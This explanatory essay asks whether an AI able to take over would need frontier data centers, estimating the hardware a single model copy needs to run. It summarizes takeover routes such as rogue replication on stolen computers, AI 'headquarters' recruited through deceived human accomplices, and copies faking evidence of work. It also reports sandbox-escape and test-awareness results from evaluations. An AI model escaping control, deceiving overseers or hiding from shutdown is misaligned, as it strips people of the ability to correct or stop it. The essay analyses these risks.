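# Does an AI able to take over need frontier-scale hardware?

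## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

The most capable AI systems run on specialized chips in large data centers, which are sites full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. These sites are hard to hide, and their operators can cut the power. Some people find this reassuring about the risk of an AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. How reassuring it should be depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI would need, which may be much less than today's best AI uses.

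### The reassuring argument

In public the idea usually comes in a short form. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump's version, that people "always have something to stop them". With the data centers put in, the argument has four steps:

1. Frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given date, need large data centers.
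2. Large data centers are few and visible.
3. So a dangerous AI would be running in one of a small number of known places.
4. So people could find it and switch it off.

The claim about frontier models has decent support. Clark (2025) observed in *Import AI 432* that AI's computing demands leave a few providers hosting a tiny set of very large, powerful systems, and that those providers can exercise significant control over them.

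Frontier-scale data centers are few and visible. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, lists 96 AI data centers around the world. Together they have a power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Their cooling equipment makes them easy to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that analysts identify chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, use them to estimate a site's power capacity, and check the estimate against permits and company statements. The hardware also has few owners. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute (computing power) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These counts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip.

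Still, the list is incomplete. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of the rest is presumably in other big data centers that Epoch AI hasn't reached yet, since its coverage has grown fast from late 2025, when it included 13 American sites with about 15% of the world total. A picture of a building's chillers gives a fair idea of its capacity but doesn't show which model is running inside.

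*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, and that they can track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors to help locate it. But knowing where the hardware is may not be enough. Axios notes that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, adds that companies are reluctant to shut down systems that bring in revenue, and that a clever AI could have code running elsewhere before its operators noticed.

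Most of these are doubts about whether people would use the switch in time, and they would matter even if every dangerous AI needed the largest site. The hardware objection instead challenges the argument's starting assumption that a dangerous AI needs such a site.

### The objection from the least capable dangerous model

The conclusion that people could find and switch off a dangerous AI follows only if even the least capable dangerous model needs a large data center. Showing that frontier models need one is not enough, because if a model well short of the frontier could do the damage, the size of the frontier model's data center has no bearing on where a dangerous AI could run.

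The *danger threshold* is the lowest level of capability at which an AI system could make a serious contribution to a takeover. People disagree about where it lies. The *minimum dangerous footprint* is the least hardware that can run one working copy of a model at that threshold. *Dispersed hardware* means computers outside large data centers, such as gaming PCs, workstations, and single servers in offices and universities, which can't be found by looking for cooling towers. One of the escape routes on the If Anyone Builds It page is an AI that works out how to run "much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers". Whether that is possible depends on the minimum dangerous footprint.

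When a frontier model first crosses the danger threshold, it is probably also the least capable dangerous model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains how the two later become different models. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. This has an "access effect", in that more actors can afford a model of that level, and a "performance effect", in that the same budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first. Companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually research collectives and individuals do too, but by then the biggest spenders have better models.

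Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to follow the same course as harmless ones. Most would appear first in general-purpose models that take a great deal of compute, though a few may arise in specialized models that take little. Their account is conceptual, with no measured rates, and it concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the footprint concerns the compute needed to run one. But the order of events applies to both. The reassuring argument is strongest when a dangerous capability is new, and it weakens as the capability spreads to models that need less compute.

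### What it takes to run a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. The software first cuts the question into *tokens*, short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model then writes its answer one token at a time.

To produce each token it uses its *parameters*, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and they form a very big file that has to be in the memory of the chips that do the work, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* explains, from the point of view of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that each GPU has a fixed amount of memory for parameters, so a frontier model needs many GPUs. Technicians connect eight of them in a box called a node, then connect the nodes into a cluster. Memory is therefore the first thing to check when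 someone claims that a model could run on a particular machine. If the parameters don't fit, the machine has to keep fetching them from a much slower disk, and the answer about the tablecloth may take hours.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the *active parameters*, for any one token. The name Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, for example, indicates that the model has 35 billion parameters in total, about 3 billion of them active. Using fewer parameters per token reduces computation but not storage, because a different 3 billion may be active for the next token, so all 35 billion must stay available.

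For every new token, the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes it can read each second, and it often determines how fast a single copy of the model writes. A machine can have enough memory for a model but too little bandwidth to run it at a useful speed, so a model that "runs at home" may still be too slow to be useful.

*Quantization* means rounding each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. This shrinks the file and reduces how much data the chip has to read per token. It also lowers the model's quality, slightly if the rounding is mild but seriously if it is severe.

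All of this is *inference*, which means running a model that already exists. *Training*, which produces the parameters, is a far bigger job. A developer may keep a huge number of chips busy for weeks or months to train one frontier model. The parameters are then stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough memory can run the model without repeating the training. A statement such as "this model needed a giant data center" usually describes the hardware used for training, not the hardware needed to run one copy.

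The other reason data centers are so large is the number of customers. To answer them all without delay, the company loads the same parameters onto many separate groups of chips. Each loaded group is a copy, or instance, of the model, and as Pilz and colleagues note, a developer can run as many instances as its supply of compute allows. A single copy can also serve many customers together, because the chip can apply the parameters it has just read to several conversations at once. Serving customers from shared copies in one place is much cheaper than giving each of them a private copy that sits idle most of the day. A frontier data center therefore holds many copies, often of several models, alongside training runs and experiments. People often mistake the size of the whole data center for the amount of hardware one copy needs, which makes the reassuring argument look stronger than it is.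 Still, one copy running in a spare room could not do everything that a data center full of copies can.

People outside the company can run a model only if they have the file containing its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on sufficient hardware, and the developer can't recall it or switch it off afterwards. Open-weight models can be large, and Clark describes running them as non-trivial, although he also reports on Exo, a project that lets people join different kinds of computers into a homebrew cluster. Others are easy to run. Raffel, in *Small personalized language models*, picks out Qwen3.6 35B-A3B because it works at useful speeds on a recent MacBook Pro. He adds that it scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a well-regarded commercial model from 2025, on one composite benchmark, though he grants that such benchmarks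 measure usefulness imperfectly. Weights that a company keeps private can also get out if a thief or the AI itself copies the file.

An AI's capability depends on both the model's parameters and the program around the model, called the *harness*. The harness connects the model to the user, controls how it works through a task, and gives it tools such as web search or code execution. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* says the harness matters as much as the model and stresses that improving it doesn't require a data center. A model stored on someone's hard drive for a year can become more capable, without being changed, when someone writes a better harness for it.

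### Comparing two quantities that both move

The dispute is about whether the minimum dangerous footprint is larger than what dispersed hardware can run. If it is, a dangerous AI is confined to places that people can watch. If it isn't, the AI could be almost anywhere.

Both quantities change over time. The footprint of a fixed level of capability falls as developers get more out of each parameter, quantize with less loss and write better harnesses. Dispersed hardware improves as people replace old graphics cards with new ones. One measure of the combined effect is the *consumer lag*, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a model that fits on one consumer graphics card matching it. Both trends bring the footprint closer to what dispersed hardware can run, so a comparison that was correct two years ago may be wrong today. The table gives the possible outcomes.

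| Minimum dangerous footprint | What would bring this about | What happens to the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Above dispersed hardware for good | Dangerous capability has a high floor that no efficiency gain removes, and dispersed hardware never catches up with it | It holds: a dangerous AI always needs a large site |
| Above dispersed hardware for some years | Falling footprints and better home computers meet at some later date | It holds until then, and the number of years left is what matters |
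| Already below dispersed hardware | Machines that people own today have enough memory and speed for a model at the danger threshold | It fails as soon as someone has such a model |

A claim that the footprint is "already below" can refer to existing models or to models that someone could in principle build, and people often confuse the two. *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that a home computer from 1995 could run AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities). If he is right, people have had sufficient hardware at home for some thirty years and only the software is missing. That would undermine long-term plans that rely on monitoring data centers, but it tells us little about what an AI could do on a home computer this year.

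The danger threshold may also move, which could have the opposite effect. If the threshold depends on an AI's advantage over its opponents, a model that would have been dangerous against today's defenses may be harmless against defenders with much better models. According to Pilz and colleagues, the biggest spenders normally keep their lead while older capabilities spread, which would help those defenders. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, suggests that the lead is shrinking. It reports that models with modest resources are approaching the best ones, and that in the three researchers' own model of the trend, the extra return on raw compute falls substantially. Their result is about prominent measures of AI capability, though, and two models with similar scores may still differ a lot in a real conflict.

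The boundary between dispersed hardware and large data centers isn't sharp either. A few racks of chips in an ordinary commercial building fall between a gaming PC and a gigawatt campus, and would be hard but not impossible for the authorities to find.

Answering the question requires choosing which capability counts as dangerous, estimating the hardware needed to run an AI with that capability, and comparing this with what dispersed machines can run now and in the coming years. Tests of small models and estimates of the minimum hardware for a human-level AI help check the hardware estimate. The remaining steps are to estimate how many copies a takeover would need and to judge how much reassurance the hardware requirement still provides.

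## Choosing the capability that counts as dangerous

Whether a dangerous AI could run on a gaming PC depends partly on what counts as dangerous, which could mean a model that helps terrorists or one that can outwit governments. The danger threshold therefore has to be chosen before estimating the hardware. Writers on AI risk have used at least five thresholds, listed here roughly from lowest to highest.

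| Capability | Assumed route to takeover | What else the route needs |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a malicious person do great harm | The person does damage from which society doesn't recover | Someone with the will and the means, and an AI able to take control afterwards |
| Surviving and earning money without human control | Copies spread over rented or stolen computers and gather resources | A way to turn money and persistence into power |
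| Doing science at the level of John von Neumann | One or a few copies invent and use a weapon, such as a new pandemic | A way to keep the machines running afterwards |
| Matching a large population of skilled humans | Very many copies out-earn, out-research and finally overpower people | Hardware for all the copies, and cooperation among them |
| Being far beyond any human | The AI plans better than its opponents and invents technology they can't resist | Very little, once such an AI exists |

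### Helping people do harm

Developers already have to deal with the lowest of these capabilities. Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

The case for putting the danger threshold here is that a would-be attacker already has a goal, a pair of hands and perhaps a laboratory, so the model only has to fill gaps in knowledge. But if a terrorist kills a million people with an AI's advice, people still run the governments, armies and power stations afterwards, so the AI has not taken over. The attack might weaken a society enough for an AI to take over later, but that AI would still have to be capable of doing so.

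Proving that a small model can do harm doesn't prove that it could take over, and treating the first as proof of the second is the most common mistake in the debate. A typical argument is that an open-weight model of moderate size knows quite a lot about genetic engineering, and a clever and malicious person could use its advice to make something deadly, so the danger already runs on dispersed hardware. That may be right if "the danger" means misuse, which would be a serious problem. But it is weak evidence about takeover, because the person has the intention, makes the judgments and does the physical work. An experiment that measures how much a model adds to a person's abilities can't show what the model would achieve with nobody helping it and many people trying to stop it.

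### Surviving without human control

A model that can pay for its own computers doesn't need a malicious user to be dangerous. It copies its parameters to computers that its developer doesn't control, earns money through honest work or fraud, and spends the money on more computers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has analyzed this scenario under the name "rogue replication".

An AI with this ability can wait for better hardware or a better harness, and people can't get rid of it by switching off one site. But the ability to survive falls far short of the ability to take over. Some computer worms and criminal gangs have lasted for years without coming close to governing anyone. An escaped model whose abilities stay the same also falls behind, as developers release stronger models that security teams can use against it.

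Living off the human economy is also much easier than living without it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that a power-seeking AI's willingness to wipe out humanity depends on whether it could keep the power on and replace its chips by itself. He imagines an otherwise empty Earth with one AI server, one solar cell and one remotely operated robot. The robot builds a second one from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and so on. He says this basically would not work if operating each robot in real time took 10,000 high-end GPUs. So the hardware needed per copy affects whether an AI could do without people, as well as where it could hide.

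### Science at von Neumann's level

Byrnes also sets a standard for the AI itself, which he calls "human-level". He means an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. He thinks this is about the level at which an AI could devise and carry out catastrophic plans. He also thinks one or a few such AIs could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a novel pandemic. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run such an AI at human speed.

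One objection to a fixed standard like this is that the threshold for danger rises as the defenders' own AI improves. If a gaming PC can run an AI as capable as John von Neumann, a data center can run a far better one, and presumably more responsible people will control it. Byrnes replies that those people may still fail to protect everyone else. They may not try, they may fail to coordinate, or attack may be easier than defense. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new and sometimes more dangerous properties. It hasn't been banned, even though the world has plenty of clever people and powerful institutions.

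A fixed threshold for dangerous capability makes more sense for pandemics than for hacking. Protecting a whole population from a new virus takes vaccines, factories and cooperation between governments, and a smart AI can't speed up all of that. Software makers, by contrast, have the motive and the means to fix their products. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), says that his team has spent the year hardening the Firefox browser with successive Claude models, and that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

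Byrnes's standard has another weakness as a takeover threshold. An AI that kills most people still has to run the world afterwards, which again raises the problem of the robots and their chips. But his definition does guard against a common confusion, because other people use "human-level" for something much easier. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus had a question about human-parity AI, and Byrnes finds it plausible that an AI could pass that test while still being "a full paradigm-shift away" from any that posed a direct existential risk. A small model that matches people on an exam may therefore still be far less capable than von Neumann.

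### Large numbers, or superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a large population of AIs could be dangerous even if each copy is less brilliant than von Neumann. He considers an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the copies cooperate to overthrow humanity. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

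He accepts that people could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. The copies would therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human accomplices, recruited through deception, threats or genuine promises, could rent the servers and buy the land. Since the site would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Or the copies could stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

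This route doesn't require AIs to exceed human ability, and companies would have good commercial reasons to create the copies themselves. But the AIs would have to cooperate, perhaps even when rival companies had built them for different purposes. Critics object that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this won't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate. His conclusion follows from that assumption, but it doesn't establish how likely the assumption is. The route also requires enough hardware to run the whole population of AIs. One AI of this kind on one gaming PC is roughly equivalent to one skilled remote worker, and it could not overpower a government.

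The highest threshold comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky summarizes Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which includes designing better AI, hacking software around the world, manipulating people, getting rich quickly, and developing cheap weapons that can defeat armies. Hardly anyone doubts that an AI with all of these would be dangerous, but superintelligence is too demanding as a *minimum* unless someone shows that a less capable AI could not take over.

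People who find the hardware argument reassuring sometimes make the mistake of assuming that only a superintelligence could take over. They point out that many years will pass between the first superintelligence in a giant data center and one that runs on a few consumer graphics cards. They may be right about the delay, but an AI of ordinary human ability might be able to take over with enough accomplices or enough copies of itself. To defend the higher threshold, they would have to explain why those routes fail, for instance because accomplices would talk or because the copies couldn't coordinate unnoticed.

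Pessimists who set a lower threshold must also assume that the plan uses more copies or more human help, since each copy is less capable. More copies need more hardware, and each additional accomplice might go to the police. Ability, number of copies and human help may partly substitute for one another, in which case there is no single danger threshold. For an AI with few copies and few helpers, the threshold is probably well above bare survival and near Byrnes's standard, but it could be lower for an AI with millions of copies.

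### What current models have reached

AI developers publish capability thresholds, and in 2026 their models crossed several. Each of these covers a capability that an AI might use in a takeover, though none is a threshold for takeover itself.

In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can devise and execute a complete new attack strategy against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

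Most of the evidence OpenAI describes is about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

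An AI trying to spread over other people's computers would find these abilities very useful, so this is the published finding closest to the survival threshold. But breaking into a machine is only part of surviving. The AI would also have to keep its access while people tried to remove it, pay for what it couldn't steal, and decide what to do next over weeks or months. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorized action by the model as separate dangers that need separate safeguards.

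Anthropic uses a different threshold. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Mythos 5.2 has also nearly reached the maximum on ExploitBench, yet Anthropic says the model hasn't reached its second cyber tier. That tier requires a model to conduct operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". The two companies probably reached different verdicts partly because their definitions differ, and an escaped AI would need the persistence that Anthropic's definition includes. Mowshowitz fairly complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed its mind.

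Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means serious help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 means serious help with developing novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 either. Both levels concern how much a model helps people who want a weapon, so neither measures how well the model would do on its own.

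The tests behind the CB-2 decision also give some idea of how far Mythos 5.2 is from von Neumann. Teams used it on scientific planning tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant papers and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

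Some evidence points the other way. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Help Net Security explains that, for one of the physics problems, the model finished a calculation that had been too laborious to complete in 2003. This work is impressive, but people had already posed the questions. Von Neumann was also good at choosing questions, and the biology tests suggest that the models are much weaker at this.

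Findings have changed fastest for AI research. In July, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its November 9 card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model hadn't met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that the company had met it, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 itself has met the threshold. He points out that Anthropic estimates the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval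 from 1.62 to 2.28, so the company can't rule out a doubling.

An outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced a similar number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remain in control. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimated, or much of what speeds up one person's work doesn't speed up the company's progress.

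Mowshowitz reports that METR also thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Developers' own conclusions also call for caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that was poor evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and other faults.

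Even a confirmed doubling would be the result of a company's staff, chips and AI models working together. A single copy on a stolen computer would have neither the staff nor the chips. The finding matters more to people who put the danger threshold at a "seed AI", a model just good enough to keep improving itself from then on. But designing a better model takes experiments and usually large training runs, so a seed AI would still need something like a data center unless it could improve itself using only a better harness and more efficient software.

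Anthropic also rates the risk of unsafe behavior by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, but this doesn't mean the model couldn't do much damage. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without people noticing. Most of the others concern whether a model would try to cause harm and whether safeguards would prevent it. Safeguards such as monitoring cover copies on Anthropic's own systems, but a thief who took the weights would have the model without those safeguards.

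Results about what a model tends to do need the same care. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment) and gave them tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model behaved better in these tests, but it isn't less able to escape. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in its output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

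### If the threshold is still ahead

No published finding shows that a current model could take over on its own, and the weaknesses in judgment and independent research suggest that the models still fall short of Byrnes's standard, though perhaps not by much. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that if trends continue, AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, but also might not. That is a commentator's guess, though the measured acceleration at Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss.

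If the threshold is above the frontier, the first dangerous model will probably be large, since the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first. Byrnes doubts this will hold for human-level AI. He argues that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might discover a much more efficient kind of algorithm and develop it on the machines they had. This could happen, but it requires a breakthrough that the biggest developers miss, while those developers' current methods are still producing rapid gains.

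The model that crosses the threshold may also be one the public hasn't seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. So released models are a slightly outdated guide to whether the threshold has been crossed. A new internal model would at least start out on its developer's own hardware, in the kind of place the reassuring argument is about.

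A dangerous AI that at first runs only at large sites wouldn't necessarily be confined to them for long. Faster AI research can bring the first dangerous model sooner, and it can also help developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. How long only large sites can run a dangerous AI depends on how much hardware one copy needs and how quickly that amount falls.

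## Converting a model into a hardware requirement

Whether a machine can run a model depends on whether the model fits in its memory and how fast the machine can generate tokens. The speed in tokens per second is roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data the machine must read for each token. The arithmetic is simple when the developer has published the model's size, but the leading companies don't publish it for their best models.

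### Memory

The weights come first. Eight bits make a byte, so:

*memory for weights (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A *dense* model uses all of its parameters for every token. A dense model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for released models, and 13.5 GB when quantized to 4 bits.

The machine also needs working memory. A model writing its thousandth token has to take the previous 999 into account, and to avoid processing them all again it keeps some numbers about each one. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in it. It grows with the length of the text:

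*working memory (bytes) = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens*

Layers are the processing stages that each token passes through, and heads are the parts of a layer that store keys and values. The formula multiplies by 2 because each head stores both keys and values. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* applies the formula to Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers, each with 8 heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token, about a third of a megabyte. For 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, it takes about 40 GB, which is more than the 35 GB that the weights would take at 4 bits each.

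The hardware must have room for the AI's working memory as well as its weights. An AI that answers a single question needs hardly any working memory, but one that pursues a plan for weeks may need a lot, unless it keeps notes in files and rereads them.

### Speed

To write a token, the chip reads each active parameter and does about two calculations with it, a multiplication and an addition. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), an H100 can do about 590 low-precision calculations in the time it takes to read one byte. So the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, and bandwidth limits the speed of a single copy:

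*maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8)*

A fuller calculation adds the KV cache to the bytes that the chip must read. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn does this for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, serving 64 conversations at once on hardware with a bandwidth of 6.7 TB per second, about that of two H100s. At each step, the hardware reads 69.3 GB of weights and 16.1 GB of cache in 12.75 milliseconds and produces one new token for every conversation.

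For one conversation, the same formula gives about 10.4 milliseconds per step. Adding the other 63 makes each step less than a quarter longer, which is why companies save so much by processing many customers' conversations together. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) calculates that one rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips could economically serve about 2,000 conversations at once, generating some 128,000 tokens a second in total.

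An escaped AI would get the same benefit on a smaller scale. A machine that can run one copy can often run dozens of conversations at once, if it has enough working memory for them all. The first copy needs most of the hardware, and each additional copy needs little more.

The formula gives an upper limit. Finn reports in *Inference Arithmetic* that real systems reach 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput. But models read much faster than they write, because they can process all the tokens in a prompt at once. In Finn's example, reading a 1,024-token prompt takes 37 milliseconds, while writing a reply of the same length takes 13 seconds.

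### A gaming card and a server

The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory and leaves 10.5 GB free. If it needed as much working memory per token as Llama-3.1-70B, the free memory would hold about 32,000 tokens. Because it is smaller, it would probably need less per token and could handle a longer text. With a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second, about that of Nvidia's RTX 4090, the card could generate at most 1,000 ÷ 13.5, or about 74, tokens a second. Even a fifth of that is faster than most people read. These figures don't show whether a model of this size could do anything dangerous.

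Mistral Large 4, a French model, is about forty times as large, with 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active (Mistral, 2026). When the preview came out, Franzen (2026) gave the active count as 49 billion in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Anyone has been able to download the weights since October 29, when Stanciuc (2026) published *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

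At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 525 GB. Practical 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which bring Nvidia's NVFP4 format to about 4.5 bits per parameter and the total to 590 GB. This fits on a standard eight-chip AI server with 80 GB per chip, or 640 GB in total, and leaves 50 GB for working memory. At Llama's rate, that would hold about 150,000 tokens, far short of the million that Mistral Large 4 can accept. Mistral (2025) says that its previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, runs at 4 bits on a single server with eight H100s or eight of the older A100s.

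Mistral Large 4 has to read 26 GB of active parameters from memory for each token. Eight H100s have a combined memory bandwidth of about 27 TB per second, so they could generate at most around 1,000 tokens a second. The real speed would be much lower, partly because the chips exchange results many times for each token. For this reason, *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) includes network bandwidth and delay in its model of inference speed, along with arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The server would still be more than fast enough to run one copy.

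No gaming card can hold this model. A PC could keep the weights on a solid-state drive and fetch the active ones for each token, but at 7 GB per second, a good speed for such a drive, each token would take nearly four seconds. A workstation with 768 GB of ordinary memory could generate at most about 15 tokens a second if it read that memory at 400 GB per second, which some server processors can do. Someone who can accept a slow copy therefore doesn't strictly need the eight-chip server.

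Franzen reports that Mistral used 4,000 GPUs for about two months to train the model, 500 times as many as one copy needs to run. A very large model may therefore need a data center for training but only a single server to run. The server is expensive, but a university department could own one and keep it in an ordinary server room.

Mistral Large 4 is also weaker than the best closed models. Mistral reports that graders in a blind comparison of code preferred its answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22% of prompts. Mistral Large 4 therefore shows that a trillion-parameter model fits on one server, but not that a frontier model does.

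### What quantization costs

Both examples assume 4 bits per parameter, so they depend on how much quality a model loses at that level of compression. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, a 4-bit number 16, and a 2-bit number 4. Compression software limits this loss by dividing the parameters into small groups and giving each group its own scaling factor, so that the few available values cover the range the group uses.

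NVIDIA says its 4-bit format preserves accuracy, but it sells the chips that run the format, so its claim is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Mistral offers its own models in compressed formats, which is somewhat better evidence because poor results would hurt its reputation. However, Mistral also wants as many people as possible to be able to run its models.

Information theory suggests a limit on how few bits per parameter a model can be compressed to, because a file can't hold more information than it has bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two earlier studies of how much factual knowledge a language model can store, which found about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the higher figure is right and a model stores as much as it can, 4 bits per parameter is barely enough and 2 bits must lose a good deal of that knowledge. Many models probably store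 less than they could, so the real limit may be lower.

A small average loss can also have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that quantization reduces a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98.5%. A test of single steps would barely show the difference, but the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would fall from 37% to 22%. A good agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes, but exam scores are still not enough to judge whether a compressed model could survive on its own for weeks. That requires testing it on long tasks.

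Quantizing below 4 bits probably can't reduce the memory footprint much further. Going from 16 bits to 4 divides the memory by four, but going from 4 to 2 would only halve it, with a much greater loss of quality. Beyond 4 bits, large reductions are more likely to come from better training or better designs. An estimate shouldn't combine a model's benchmark scores at 16 bits with its memory footprint at 2 bits, because no single version of the model has both.

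### Splitting a model over home computers

Someone without a server could try joining many home computers. At 4 bits, Mistral Large 4 would need at least 22 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Each computer would hold a few of the model's layers, run them, and send the intermediate result to the next computer. The last computer would produce a token and send it back to the first, which could only then start on the next token.

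These messages are small enough for home internet connections to carry, but the delays between computers slow the copy down. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, 20 hops take a second, and the copy writes about one token a second. Reading the active parameters would add only about 26 milliseconds in total, so faster graphics cards would hardly help.

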